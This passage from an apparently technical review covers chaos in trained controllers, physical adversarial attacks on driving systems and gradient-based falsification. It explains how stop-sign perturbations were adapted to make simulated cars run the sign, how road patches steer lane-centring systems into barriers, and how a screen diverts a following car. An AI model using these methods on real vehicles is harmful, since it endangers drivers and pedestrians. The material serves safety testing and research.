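With k = 0.2, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9, so a deviation of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00005 after fifty steps. With no control, a is 1.1 and the same deviation grows to about 1.17. With k = 2.2, a is −1.1, so every correction overshoots the target, and the deviation switches sides at each step and grows as fast as it would without control.

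The cart and pole resemble the uncontrolled case. With typical masses and a pole one metre long, the equation given earlier implies that a pole leaning by half a degree tips past 12 degrees in about a second if nothing pushes the cart. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) defines *open-loop control* as applying a fixed sequence of actions whatever the state. Such a sequence could not balance the pole for long, because it would not respond to small differences in the lean.

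Feedback also limits the harm from an error that repeats. If the sensor in the example always reads 0.05 too high, a controller with k = 0.2 adds an unwanted 0.01 at each step. The deviation builds up as 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), which approaches but never reaches 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. In the uncontrolled system, a push of 0.01 at every step would cause a deviation of 11.6 after fifty steps. If the requirement is to stay within 0.2 of the target, and the controlled system starts at the target, no sequence of control errors of up to 0.01 per step can make it fail, even if an attacker chooses every error.

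Damping also reduces what an attacker gains by choosing the errors. The √n advantage of n well-chosen errors over random ones holds only if all the errors contribute equally to the deviation, and in the damped loop the effect of each error fades over time. Errors of 0.01 with random signs typically produce a deviation of about 0.023 in that loop, so the worst case of 0.1 is only about 4.4 times as large, however long the run.

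### The largest Lyapunov exponent

In the example, the deviation after t steps is aᵗ times the initial one. Taking the logarithm of the growth and dividing by t gives ln|a|, which is −0.105 for a = 0.9 and 0.095 for a = 1.1. The largest Lyapunov exponent extends this measure to systems in which the growth varies from state to state:

λ₁ = lim(t→∞) lim(ŝ₀→s₀) (1/t) ln( |sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

Here s and ŝ are two trajectories of the same closed loop that start very close together. They converge if the exponent is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. The limit of zero initial gap is taken before the limit of infinite time, because trajectories of a real system can't keep separating forever. A walking robot's joints, for example, have a limited range.

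The exponent is an average, so it can be negative even when a deviation temporarily grows. If a loop alternately multiplies a deviation by 2 and by 0.4, the deviation shrinks by a fifth every two steps and the exponent is about −0.11. But the deviation still doubles on every other step, which may be enough to violate a strict requirement.

A system whose state has N numbers has N Lyapunov exponents, one for each direction of growth. Their sum is the rate at which a small cloud of nearby states expands in volume. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, the system is chaotic, meaning that neighbouring trajectories separate but remain in a bounded region.

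*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives 1/λ₁ as the approximate time beyond which predictions become useless. The exact time depends only weakly on the precision of the first measurement. If λ₁ is 0.16 per step, an error grows ten-thousandfold in 58 steps, and a sensor a thousand times more precise would extend useful predictions by only 43 steps.

### Chaos in trained controllers

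Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for controllers trained on seven simulated tasks. Three were simple tasks whose state had four numbers: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four had states of 18 numbers: making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a "cheetah" run. They trained controllers with three algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 learn directly from recorded experience, while Dreamer V3 learns a model of the task and trains its controller on the model's predictions. They compared the trained controllers with one that took no action.

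To estimate the exponents, they placed a perturbation of size 0.0001 along each dimension of the state and followed its growth for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps they rescaled the perturbations and made them perpendicular again, because otherwise all of them would have turned towards the direction of fastest growth and stopped growing once the trajectories were far apart. They averaged the logarithm of the growth over the run and repeated the procedure from 20 initial states, for three separately trained controllers per task and algorithm.

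With the passive controller, the largest exponent was zero on every task. On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 produced stable loops, while Dreamer V3 produced mildly chaotic ones. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic loops. In one experiment, a SAC controller ran the same walker several times with the initial torso angle shifted by as little as 0.0005 degrees. The runs diverged significantly after about 50 steps and earned noticeably different total rewards.

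A control loop may be chaotic and still perform its task. On the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's trajectories separated but their rewards converged, because the system kept moving unpredictably within a region where rewards were high. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the rewards were chaotic too. In such tasks, a controller may do well on average and still fail in a run whose starting state differs from that of a successful run by less than any sensor could measure. Chaos also interferes with gradients computed through a long run, which makes these failures harder to search for.

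Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by adding a term to Dreamer V3's training loss. The learned model is random, so its predictions from the same state differ. They generated three predictions from each state and penalised the variance among the predicted states and among the model's internal states. The table gives the results without and with this regularisation. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

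| Task | Exponent without | Exponent with | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
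| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

Only the point mass became stable, and the swing-up task became more chaotic. Among the harder tasks, the standing walker improved most, with a small deviation taking 11 steps to double instead of 4. When the walker had to walk, the doubling time rose only from 4.3 to 4.9 steps.

They also tested six of the tasks with random noise in every observation. Regularisation improved the reward on four and made little difference for the standing walker and the cheetah. These results did not match the changes in the exponents. The standing walker's exponent fell the most of the six, while the swing-up task's reward improved even though its exponent had risen. An exponent describes the growth of a single, extremely small deviation, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of large errors at every step.

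In a later paper, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) trace the chaos to rewards that leave part of the state unconstrained. The reward for a walking humanoid, for instance, depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so training does not directly encourage the controller to correct a deviation in an arm. As a remedy, they run a trained controller from 128 initial states, keep the trajectory with the highest reward, and train the controller further with a new reward for staying close to that trajectory and moving along it.

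For SAC controllers, this reduced the exponent by a factor of 8 to 56. On the humanoid walking task it fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, and the average reward rose slightly because the robot fell over less often. Deviations that used to double every four steps now grow about thirtyfold over 1,000 steps.

The results were weaker for PPO, another common training algorithm. The exponent rose on one of the six tasks, and the reward fell on all five for which the paper gives both figures. A PPO controller for a standing humanoid ended with an exponent of 0.0036, which indicates low sensitivity to small deviations, but its average reward was 13 out of 1,000, so it could not do the task.

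### Stop signs seen from a moving car

Many driving systems pass information through several stages. A detector finds objects in each camera frame, a tracker links the detections over time, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. A perturbation that fools the detector can be harmless if a later stage makes up for the error.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the movement of the car would defeat most attacks. They made adversarial images of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which corresponds to several metres for a full-size sign. At the shorter distance, the detector found 29 percent of the signs altered by an iterative gradient attack and 65 percent of the unaltered ones. At the longer distance, the figures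 were 27 and 28 percent, so the attack had almost no effect, because the camera could no longer resolve the fine pattern of the perturbation.

The comparison at 1.5 metres is a weak test because the detector missed most of the unaltered signs too. A coarser perturbation, made with the fast gradient sign method against a sign classifier, worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres the detector found 7 percent of these altered signs and 30 percent of their unaltered versions. Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance, so a car approaching a sign would read it correctly in most frames. They left open whether one perturbation could work at many distances. Later attacks achieved this by averaging the gradient over many image sizes during the search, the same technique that broke randomised image defences.

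These later attacks fooled detectors over a range of distances, but their designers had measured success frame by frame. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether the attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from a road at 4 to 45 metres, and calculated how often each of four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. They then deleted detections at random in a driving simulator to match those rates. The rest of the simulated system was a standard tracker, the planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and ordinary feedback controllers.

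The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2 percent against its detector, yet none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line. The tests covered speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each.

The 71.2 percent figure overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over the nine distance ranges, and in the five furthest the detector could not detect even an unaltered sign. Calculated the same way, the detector's failure rate without any attack was about 66 percent.

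Tracking explains much of the rest, because a tracker keeps an object in memory when the detector misses it and deletes it only after a set number of consecutive misses, typically 5 to 40 frames. If a detector misses each frame independently with a probability of 70 percent, the chance that it misses 40 given frames in a row is less than one in a million. At 98 percent, the chance is 45 percent. A modest difference in the detector's error rate can therefore determine whether the planner ever loses the sign. Misses were independent in the simulation, but consecutive frames are similar, so real misses may cluster into longer runs.

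The effect of the errors also depends on how far the car is from the sign when they occur. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. In one case, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had it in memory before the car had to brake. Hiding the sign within the braking distance has almost no effect, because the car has either begun to stop or can no longer stop in time.

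Wang and colleagues used these facts to improve the attacks. They restricted the search to the distances that affect braking and chose image sizes in proportion to how often the car's camera would record them, whereas earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. A sign of height L at distance D appears in the image at height s = Lf/D, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign appears at about size s is proportional to 1/s², so it appears 40 pixels high in about six times as many frames as it appears 100 pixels high.

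In the table, detector success is the average over the nine distance ranges. The violation columns give the percentage of runs in which the adapted attack made the car cross the line. The original attacks caused no violations. A dash marks speeds excluded from the comparison.

| Detector | Detector success, original | Detector success, adapted | Violations, 25 mph | Violations, 30 mph | Violations, 35 mph |
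|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2 | 87.8 | 100 | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3 | 70.4 | 40 | 100 | – |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0 | 62.3 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The adapted attack fooled YOLO v5 less often overall than the original attack fooled YOLO v2, but at 35 miles per hour it made the car run the stop sign every time. Higher speeds help the attacker because the car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks small and is easier to hide. Getting the 10 percent figure also required adding a smoothing term to the search.

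The original attacks were sometimes harmful. The one on YOLO v5 caused violations in half the runs at 35 miles per hour when the tracker deleted a sign after five missed frames and the car braked gently. An existing attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to simulated collisions in about 47 percent of runs, and in 82 percent after the attack was adapted. So the finding that detector attacks do not affect the car is limited to particular attacks, objects and settings.

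### Memory in commercial systems

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving. Large-scale tests published in 2025 covered more commercial systems. Some academic attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but few worked across systems, and overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is another kind of memory, since many of these systems remember where they have seen a sign.

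If a system keeps every sign it has recognised until the car has passed it, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed in every frame. If the sign is in view for 50 frames and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of hiding it in each, the chance of hiding it throughout is about half a percent. But the same memory should help an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that is not there. If the system has only a 10 percent chance of recognising a false sign in each frame, under the same assumptions it has a 99.5 percent chance of recognising it at least once and then keeping it. Requiring several matching detections before accepting a sign would reduce this advantage.

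### Lane centring

Automated lane centring offers less protection of this kind, because the system re-estimates the lane from every frame and steers accordingly. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in ordinary cars. Their perturbation was a printed road patch covered in grey marks that resembled dirt.

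The car limits how fast the steering can turn, so one wrong frame moves it sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour. It has to move 735 millimetres to leave its lane on a highway. But if the error persists, the steering angle can grow in proportion to time, the car's heading with the square of time, and its sideways movement with roughly the cube. At first, an attack that lasts ten times as long can therefore move the car about a thousand times as far. Feedback would normally steer the car back, but here it depends on the lane lines that the patch has falsified.

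The attacker must also account for the car's motion, which does not matter for single images. Each wrong steering movement moves the camera and so changes how the patch looks in the next frame. Sato and colleagues simulated this loop during the search, using a recorded drive along the target road. After each attacked frame, they used a simple model of the car's motion to predict its new position, then shifted and rotated the next recorded image to match. They then optimised one patch over the whole sequence. The steering calculation had no useful gradient, so they instead maximised the bend in the system's planned path.

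Simulating the car's motion made the attack much more successful. With a 36-metre patch, it succeeded in all test scenarios, compared with 50 percent for an attack that used the same objective but only varied the viewpoint at random in a single frame. With a 12-metre patch, the figures were 66 and 0 percent. Across 80 scenarios based on real driving recordings, the main version of the attack succeeded at least 97.5 percent of the time and took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds a driver typically needs to react to a hazard.

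They then tested the consequences in a driving simulator. The car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each of two settings. When a car started off centre, the control loop first steered it back towards the middle of the lane, and then the patch took effect and the same loop steered it out of the lane.

The last test used a real Toyota Camry travelling at 28 miles per hour beside cardboard boxes. Instead of putting a patch on the road, the researchers fed the car false lane data recorded in the simulator. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false data and in none of the ten without it. The lane-departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same false lane lines. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic braking never activated. The experiment shows that the car's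 other safety functions did not stop a sustained lane-detection error. It does not show whether a printed patch on a real road would cause a collision, since the researchers had tested printed patches only on a miniature road with a stationary camera.

### Attacks on complete driving systems

Newer driving systems often use one network to turn camera images directly into a planned path. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested three such systems in the CARLA driving simulator. A patch on the road made the cars stop, so they failed to complete their routes. The search that produced the patch modelled how lighting would change its appearance. Patches made without this step, or filled with random noise, did not have this effect.

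A wrong plan does not always lead to a failure. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a single patch designed to work in many scenes raised the share of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 percent for the planner DiffusionDrive. The benchmark, NAVSIM, simulates each planned path for a few seconds without replanning. On the road, a car would replan many times in those seconds and might recover, or the patch might cause more errors.

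Repeated planning can help the attacker. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the target car. The attacker prepares a set of images that each push the target's plan in a certain direction, and a rear-facing camera records how the target responds. If it turns too little, the screen switches to an image with a stronger effect. Because this feedback corrects the attack as it would correct a controller's errors, the attacker does not have to predict the target's response exactly. Small errors in each new plan add up until the target follows a different route, while still driving smoothly and obeying traffic rules. The attack diverted the target to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes, and it also worked on a small model car.

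Few experiments have run the complete loop on physical vehicles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for more of them, citing the contrast between the lane-centring and stop-sign results. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applied camera and LiDAR (laser ranging) perturbations of graded intensity to a real vehicle. Large detector errors were neither necessary nor sufficient for the vehicle to fail. One camera perturbation degraded the network's output most at intensity 4, but the vehicle failed only at intensity 5. One LiDAR perturbation caused a failure at the lowest intensity, after 10 percent of the route, and another caused a failure although the network's predictions were almost normal. Some successful runs with camera perturbations still included large departures from the intended path or unstable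 steering. A tester who tried only the perturbations that damaged the detector most would have missed some of these failures.

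## Can gradients be followed through a whole trajectory?

A controller's wrong output does harm only if the feedback loop fails to correct it. Many testers of control systems therefore search for a failure of the whole system, which is called falsification. They look for an initial state or an input signal, such as a pattern of gusts, that produces a trajectory violating a written requirement.

PGD on an image needs the gradient through one network, while a gradient-based falsification search needs it through the controller and the physics at every time step, for up to 500 consecutive steps with the cart and pole.

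### How close a run came to failing

Testers usually write requirements in temporal logic, which combines statements about the state with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "within 7 seconds". Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive if a trajectory meets it and negative if the trajectory breaks it. For the requirement that the pole angle always stays below 12 degrees, it is

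ρ = min over t of (12 − |θₜ|)

where θₜ is the lean at step t. A run that peaks at 11 degrees has a value of 1, and a run that peaks at 14 has a value of −2. "Always" becomes a minimum because the worst moment decides the result. "Eventually" becomes a maximum, because one good moment is enough. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For example, the requirement that any lean above 6 degrees must fall below 2 degrees within 50 steps has the value

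ρ = min over t of max( 6 − |θₜ| , max over u from t to t + 50 of (2 − |θᵤ|) )

Mixing units can make the measure less useful. The cart must also stay within 2.4 units of the centre, and the measure scores "and" as the smaller of the two margins. When the cart is at the centre, its margin of 2.4 is the smaller one until the pole leans more than 9.6 degrees, so the search gets no information about smaller leans. Dividing each margin by its limit solves this.

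The minima and maxima also make the robustness value non-smooth. Suppose the lean peaks at 8.0 degrees at step 40 and at 7.9 degrees at step 300. The value is 4.0 and depends only on the lean at step 40, so its gradient shows how to raise the first peak, even if the second would be much easier to raise. If the second peak overtakes the first, the gradient changes abruptly.

One remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

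−(1/k) log Σₜ exp(−k(12 − |θₜ|))

For n steps, this approximation is below the true minimum by at most log(n)/k. With 500 steps and k = 10, the error is at most 0.62 degrees. A smaller k lets more steps influence the gradient, but the approximation may then be negative for a run that met the requirement. A larger k brings back the abrupt changes.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, avoid the minimum in another way. After each simulation they find the critical time t\*, when the trajectory came closest to breaking the requirement, and the nearest point z\* at which it would have done so. For the pole, t\* is the step with the greatest lean, and z\* is the same state with the lean increased to 12 degrees. They then minimise

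J = ½ ‖s(t\*) − z\*‖²

where s(t\*) is the state at the critical time. This cost is smooth as long as t\* and z\* stay fixed. The distance to z\* is an upper limit on the robustness value of nearby trajectories, so reducing it pushes the search towards a violation.

### The backward equation

Let one step of the closed loop be

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, wₜ)

where f contains both the controller and the physics, and wₜ is the disturbance at step t. The cost J depends on the state at a final step T, here the critical time. A small change in the initial state or the disturbances spreads through the run according to

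δsₜ₊₁ = Aₜ δsₜ + Bₜ δwₜ

Aₜ and Bₜ are Jacobians, tables of the rates at which each number in the next state changes with each number in the present state and disturbance. Following every possible change forward would take a separate calculation for each one. It is cheaper to start at the end, with p_T equal to the gradient of the cost with respect to the final state, and work backwards:

pₜ = Aₜᵀ pₜ₊₁

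The vector pₜ, known as the adjoint or co-state, gives the rate at which the cost rises with each number in the state at step t. Multiplying the equation for δsₜ₊₁ by pₜ₊₁ᵀ gives

pₜ₊₁ᵀ δsₜ₊₁ = pₜᵀ δsₜ + pₜ₊₁ᵀ Bₜ δwₜ

When these equations are added up over the whole run, the intermediate states cancel and leave

δJ = p₀ᵀ δs₀ + Σₜ pₜ₊₁ᵀ Bₜ δwₜ

The gradient with respect to the initial state is therefore p₀, and the gradient with respect to the disturbance at step t is Bₜᵀ pₜ₊₁. Yaghoubi and Fainekos use the continuous-time version, in which p follows dp/dt = −Aᵀp backwards from the critical time.

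Following gradients through a trajectory uses the same calculation as finding the gradient of an image classifier, with time steps in place of layers. Differentiable simulators can do this automatically. In *A Review of Differentiable Simulators*, Newbury, Collins and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of them use automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation in a program. In a cart-pole run where an attacker can set 2,000 numbers, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient, which would take 4,000 simulations to estimate from outcomes alone.

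The backward pass needs the states from the forward pass, which can take a lot of memory in a large simulation. A program can store a few of them and recompute the rest. *Per Astronomix ad Astra* (Storcks, Thuerey and Buck, 2026), which presents a simulator for astrophysical fluids, includes a formula for this. By that formula, 30 stored states are enough to differentiate a run of 481 steps without computing any step more than twice. With 13, some steps have to run three times.

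Yaghoubi and Fainekos's search follows each gradient step with a projection, as PGD does. But PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it moves every pixel by the same amount before projecting. Their search changes each disturbance in proportion to its gradient, so the largest changes come at the times when the disturbance most affects the result. It also lengthens the step after an improvement and shortens it after a failure, whereas basic PGD keeps the step fixed.

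### The steam condenser

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested two systems whose neural controllers were trained to imitate conventional ones. The modelling program Simulink could supply the Jacobians at chosen points along a simulated run, so they did not need the equations of either system.

The first system had two state variables and a controller without memory. After the first variable rose through zero, it had to settle below 0.1 within 7 seconds. Starting from no disturbance, the gradient search found a violation by itself, but with a robustness value of only −7.7 × 10⁻⁷. A more accurate simulation might not show a violation this small.

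The second system was a steam condenser with a recurrent controller, a network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The search could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01 over 35 seconds. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds, so the robustness value could never exceed 0.25, half the width of that band. Gradient descent starting from a constant flow of 4 reduced the value from 0.206 to 0.0003. Searches starting from constant flows of 3.99 and 4.01 ended between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and none of the three found a violation.

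They then combined gradient descent with two global methods, uniform random sampling and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local minimum. The search switched to gradient descent after 50 samples without improvement under random sampling, or 30 under annealing. They ran each method 50 times, for up to 60 seconds per run.

| Search | Runs with a violation | Average lowest robustness value | Average simulations | Average time (seconds) |
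|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 0.0843 | 600 | over 60 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 0.0503 | 600 | over 60 |
| Random sampling with gradient descent | 50 | −0.0018 | 87 | 15.8 |
| Annealing with gradient descent | 50 | −0.0016 | 62 | 13.1 |

Calculating gradients roughly doubled the time per simulation, but the combined searches needed so few simulations that they still finished much sooner. The global methods supplied varied starting points, much as random restarts do for PGD, and gradient descent made the final improvements that random changes kept missing.

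The evidence comes from a single system, and the violations were slight. On average, the pressure went outside its permitted band, which was 0.5 wide, by less than 0.002. That could easily be smaller than the model's error. The search stops at the first violation, so the results do not show whether a more serious one exists.

### Differentiating only the vehicles

A tester may be able to use gradients without differentiating through the controller. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) searched for traffic that would make a self-driving car collide in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario lasted 20 seconds, or 80 steps, and the search chose the steering and acceleration of up to four other vehicles at each step, for a total of up to 640 numbers.

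The main term of the cost was the average distance between the tested car and the nearest other vehicle. Two further terms penalised the other vehicles for hitting each other and for leaving the road. A search succeeded only if the tested car collided and the other vehicles neither hit each other nor left the road.

The other vehicles affect this cost in two ways. They can move closer to the tested car, and they can change the images it receives and therefore how it drives. Computing the gradient of the second effect means differentiating through the image renderer and the driving network, which takes a lot of computation. Hanselmann and colleagues ignored this effect and differentiated only through a bicycle model, a simple set of equations for how a vehicle moves when it steers and accelerates. The gradient therefore treats the tested car's actions as fixed, but the next simulation corrects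 for this by letting the car react to the changed traffic.

They compared the methods on 80 routes with one, two or four other vehicles, with 180 seconds of computation per route:

| Search | Scenarios with a collision (%) | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7 | 1.38 |
| CMA-ES, the best black-box optimiser | 68.3 | 1.40 |
| Gradient through the whole simulation | 75.8 | 3.27 |
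| Gradient through the vehicles only | 82.5 | 1.90 |

The partial gradient did better than the full one largely because it allowed about 95 iterations in the available time instead of 55. With more time, their ranking might change. Random search came within two points of the best black-box optimiser, so many of these collisions were easy to find.

The partial gradient also works when the renderer is not differentiable. In scenarios with four other vehicles, TransFuser, a driving network that uses a camera and lidar, collided at least 80 percent of the time. For both driving networks, a rule-based expert driver could find no way to avoid a collision in about 20 percent of the scenarios, so it would be unfair to count those as failures of the network.

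Hanselmann and colleagues then retrained the first driving network on the expert's behaviour in about 240 of the solvable scenarios, mixed with ordinary driving data. Its collision rate fell from 100 to 28.6 percent on held-out scenarios, and from 17.5 to 8.1 percent on hand-made tests at busy intersections. The first drop makes the benefit look larger than it was, because the other vehicles in the held-out scenarios followed fixed paths and any change in driving style could avoid a collision. Further training on ordinary data alone reduced that rate to 57.1 percent. It did not help at the intersections, so the second drop is better evidence that the added scenarios helped.

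Ignoring the controller works here because the other vehicles can cause a collision directly. The method cannot find harmful sensor errors, since these affect the car only through its controller.

Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, also assume a known physical system and an unknown controller, but they use sets of states instead of gradients. They start with the unsafe states and work backwards to find every state from which disturbances can force a failure, whatever the controller does. A more complex controller does not make this calculation any harder. Since any controller can be made to fail from these states, they use the sets only to guide a further search for failures of the controller under test. One version handles systems with up to four state variables, and another handles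 ten or more.

### Why long gradients explode or vanish

Written out in full, the gradient with respect to the initial state is

p₀ = A₀ᵀ A₁ᵀ A₂ᵀ … A_{T−1}ᵀ p_T

It contains one Jacobian for every step. In the earlier example of a single deviation, every Jacobian is the factor a, so the gradient shrinks or grows by the same factor as the deviation.

Trained controllers can be much worse. The standing walker that Young and Pugeault measured had a largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate, of 0.1688 per step. This gives a growth factor of about 10⁷³ over 1,000 steps, which would overflow 32-bit floating-point numbers after about 525 steps.

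PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a large gradient need not be a problem in itself. But here the gradient is accurate over too short a distance to be useful. The linear prediction is that the walker's final state moves 10⁷³ times as far as its initial state. This can be right only for perturbations far smaller than the computer's rounding error, so a step of any useful size gives a result unrelated to the prediction.

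Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, demonstrated the problem on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They moved the controller's weights along a random direction and plotted the loss for runs of different lengths. The curve was smooth for short runs and jagged for longer ones. The controller chose its actions partly at random, and averaging over many random draws made the curve smooth for runs of eight steps. But the variance of the gradients grew exponentially with the length of the run. Averaging becomes impractical as runs get longer, because halving the error takes four times as many samples. A tester would differentiate with respect to disturbances instead of weights, but the same product of Jacobians appears in both gradients.

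A vanishing gradient can be a sign of gradient masking in a classifier, but it may be harmless in a control loop. If the loop is well damped, a disturbance from 50 steps ago has almost no effect, so the small gradient is correct and the search should concentrate on later disturbances.

### Contacts and switches

Gradients can also be wrong over a single step, because motion changes abruptly when a foot touches the ground or a car hits a barrier. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, illustrate the problem with a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. For example, a ball thrown with slightly random speed either clears a wall or hits it. The chance of clearing the wall rises smoothly with the intended speed. But for almost any single throw, a tiny change in speed leaves the result the same, so the gradient is zero. The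 average of these gradients is also zero, which is wrong, yet the estimate looks perfectly precise because all the samples agree.

Many simulators replace such a jump with a steep ramp. The average gradient is then correct in principle, but almost all of it comes from the rare samples that land on the ramp. Suh and colleagues call the resulting error empirical bias. In their simplest example, a gradient equals 1/β with probability β and is otherwise zero, so its true average is 1. If β is 0.001, a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about 90 percent of the time.

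The standard cart and pole has a jump even without contacts, because its controller can only push left or right with fixed strength. A tiny change in the observation almost never changes the push, so the derivative of the push is zero. The Jacobians therefore omit the controller's feedback, and the computed gradient grows exponentially even if the real loop is stable. A tester could get around this by replacing the switch with a smooth function on the backward pass, as attackers did with classifier defences that had no useful gradient.

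Collisions are a particular problem in falsification because they are often the failures the tester wants to find. KING avoids this problem by measuring the distance between vehicles before they touch and ending the run at the collision. Its bicycle model is also easy to differentiate over 80 steps. A single steering change turns the vehicle by a fixed angle, so the effect on its position grows linearly with time rather than exponentially.

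An alternative is to estimate the gradient from outcomes alone. The tester adds random noise to the disturbances many times and gives each noise pattern a weight according to how much it changed the cost. The weighted average remains correct at jumps but is usually noisier than an exact gradient. The two can be combined as

g = α g₁ + (1 − α) g₀, with α = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

where g₁ is the average of the exact gradients, g₀ is the estimate from outcomes, and V₁ and V₀ are their variances. This puts more weight on the less variable estimate. Near a jump, that may be the wrong choice, because a batch of identical zeros has no variance. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of g₁ when it differs too much from g₀.

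Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, confirmed the bias in controlled tests but found that this safeguard needed tuning for each task. On standard robot control tasks, they got strong results by weighting the two estimates by their variances at every time step, with no check for jumps. Variance thus seems to be the greater obstacle in practice, at least for training controllers. A search for collisions, however, may spend more time near jumps, where the bias matters more.

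### Shorter and smoother gradients

The simplest way to limit the growth is to differentiate over fewer steps. Short-Horizon Actor-Critic, a training method that Onoda and colleagues describe, cuts each run short and adds a learned estimate of the reward still to come. A tester could also shorten the run by starting from a state that already looks dangerous. For the standing walker, 20 steps multiply a small deviation by about 29, far less than 10⁷³. However, a short run misses failures that build up slowly, such as a car drifting out of its lane. The tester also has to show that the system can reach the dangerous starting state.

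Smoothing replaces the objective value for one disturbance signal with the average value over random variations of that signal. As Suh and colleagues explain, this removes small local minima and gives flat regions a slope, because some variations land outside them. In a chaotic system, smoothing works best with gradients estimated from outcomes. Metz and colleagues demonstrate this with a bowl-shaped curve covered in ripples. As the ripples become finer, their slopes become steeper but their height stays the same, so the variance of the exact gradients keeps growing while the variance of the estimates from outcomes does not. However, these estimates get worse as the number of inputs rises. Averaging can also hide a narrow failure, although a failure that persists under small variations is probably more likely to occur in use.

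Multiple shooting divides a run into segments and optimises the starting state of each one, so each gradient passes through only one segment. A penalty on the gaps between segments gradually closes them. Until the gaps close, the search can move through physically impossible trajectories on its way to a possible one.

Storcks and colleagues compared multiple shooting with ordinary optimisation through the whole run. They simulated two layers of fluid sliding past each other and tried to recover the initial disturbance, described by ten numbers, from the final flow. Over about 730 steps, ordinary optimisation did better. Over about 2,200 steps, in which small deviations grew roughly fortyfold, multiple shooting with eight segments reduced the average error in the initial state by about a factor of ten. In the standing walker, small deviations grow fortyfold in 22 steps, so long walking runs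 would probably need many more segments.

Multiple shooting also matched the final flow about a thousand times more closely in the long run, but the segments did not yet join exactly, so the figure describes a trajectory that could not occur. Similarly, in falsification, a violation in the last segment counts only if an unbroken simulation from the initial state reproduces it, and in a chaotic system even tiny gaps between segments could prevent that.

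### Learning how the start affects the end

A network can also learn the sensitivity of a system from simulated runs, without differentiating the system. *NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) introduced inverse sensitivity, the change in the initial state that moves the state at time t by a chosen amount. Any two simulated runs provide a training example, since the difference between their initial states produced the difference between their later states.

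*NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) used this to steer a run towards an unsafe state. The program simulates a run, measures the gap between its state at the chosen time and the unsafe target, and uses the network to estimate what change to the initial state would close part of that gap. It makes that change and repeats the process, running a new simulation every few steps to correct the network's errors.

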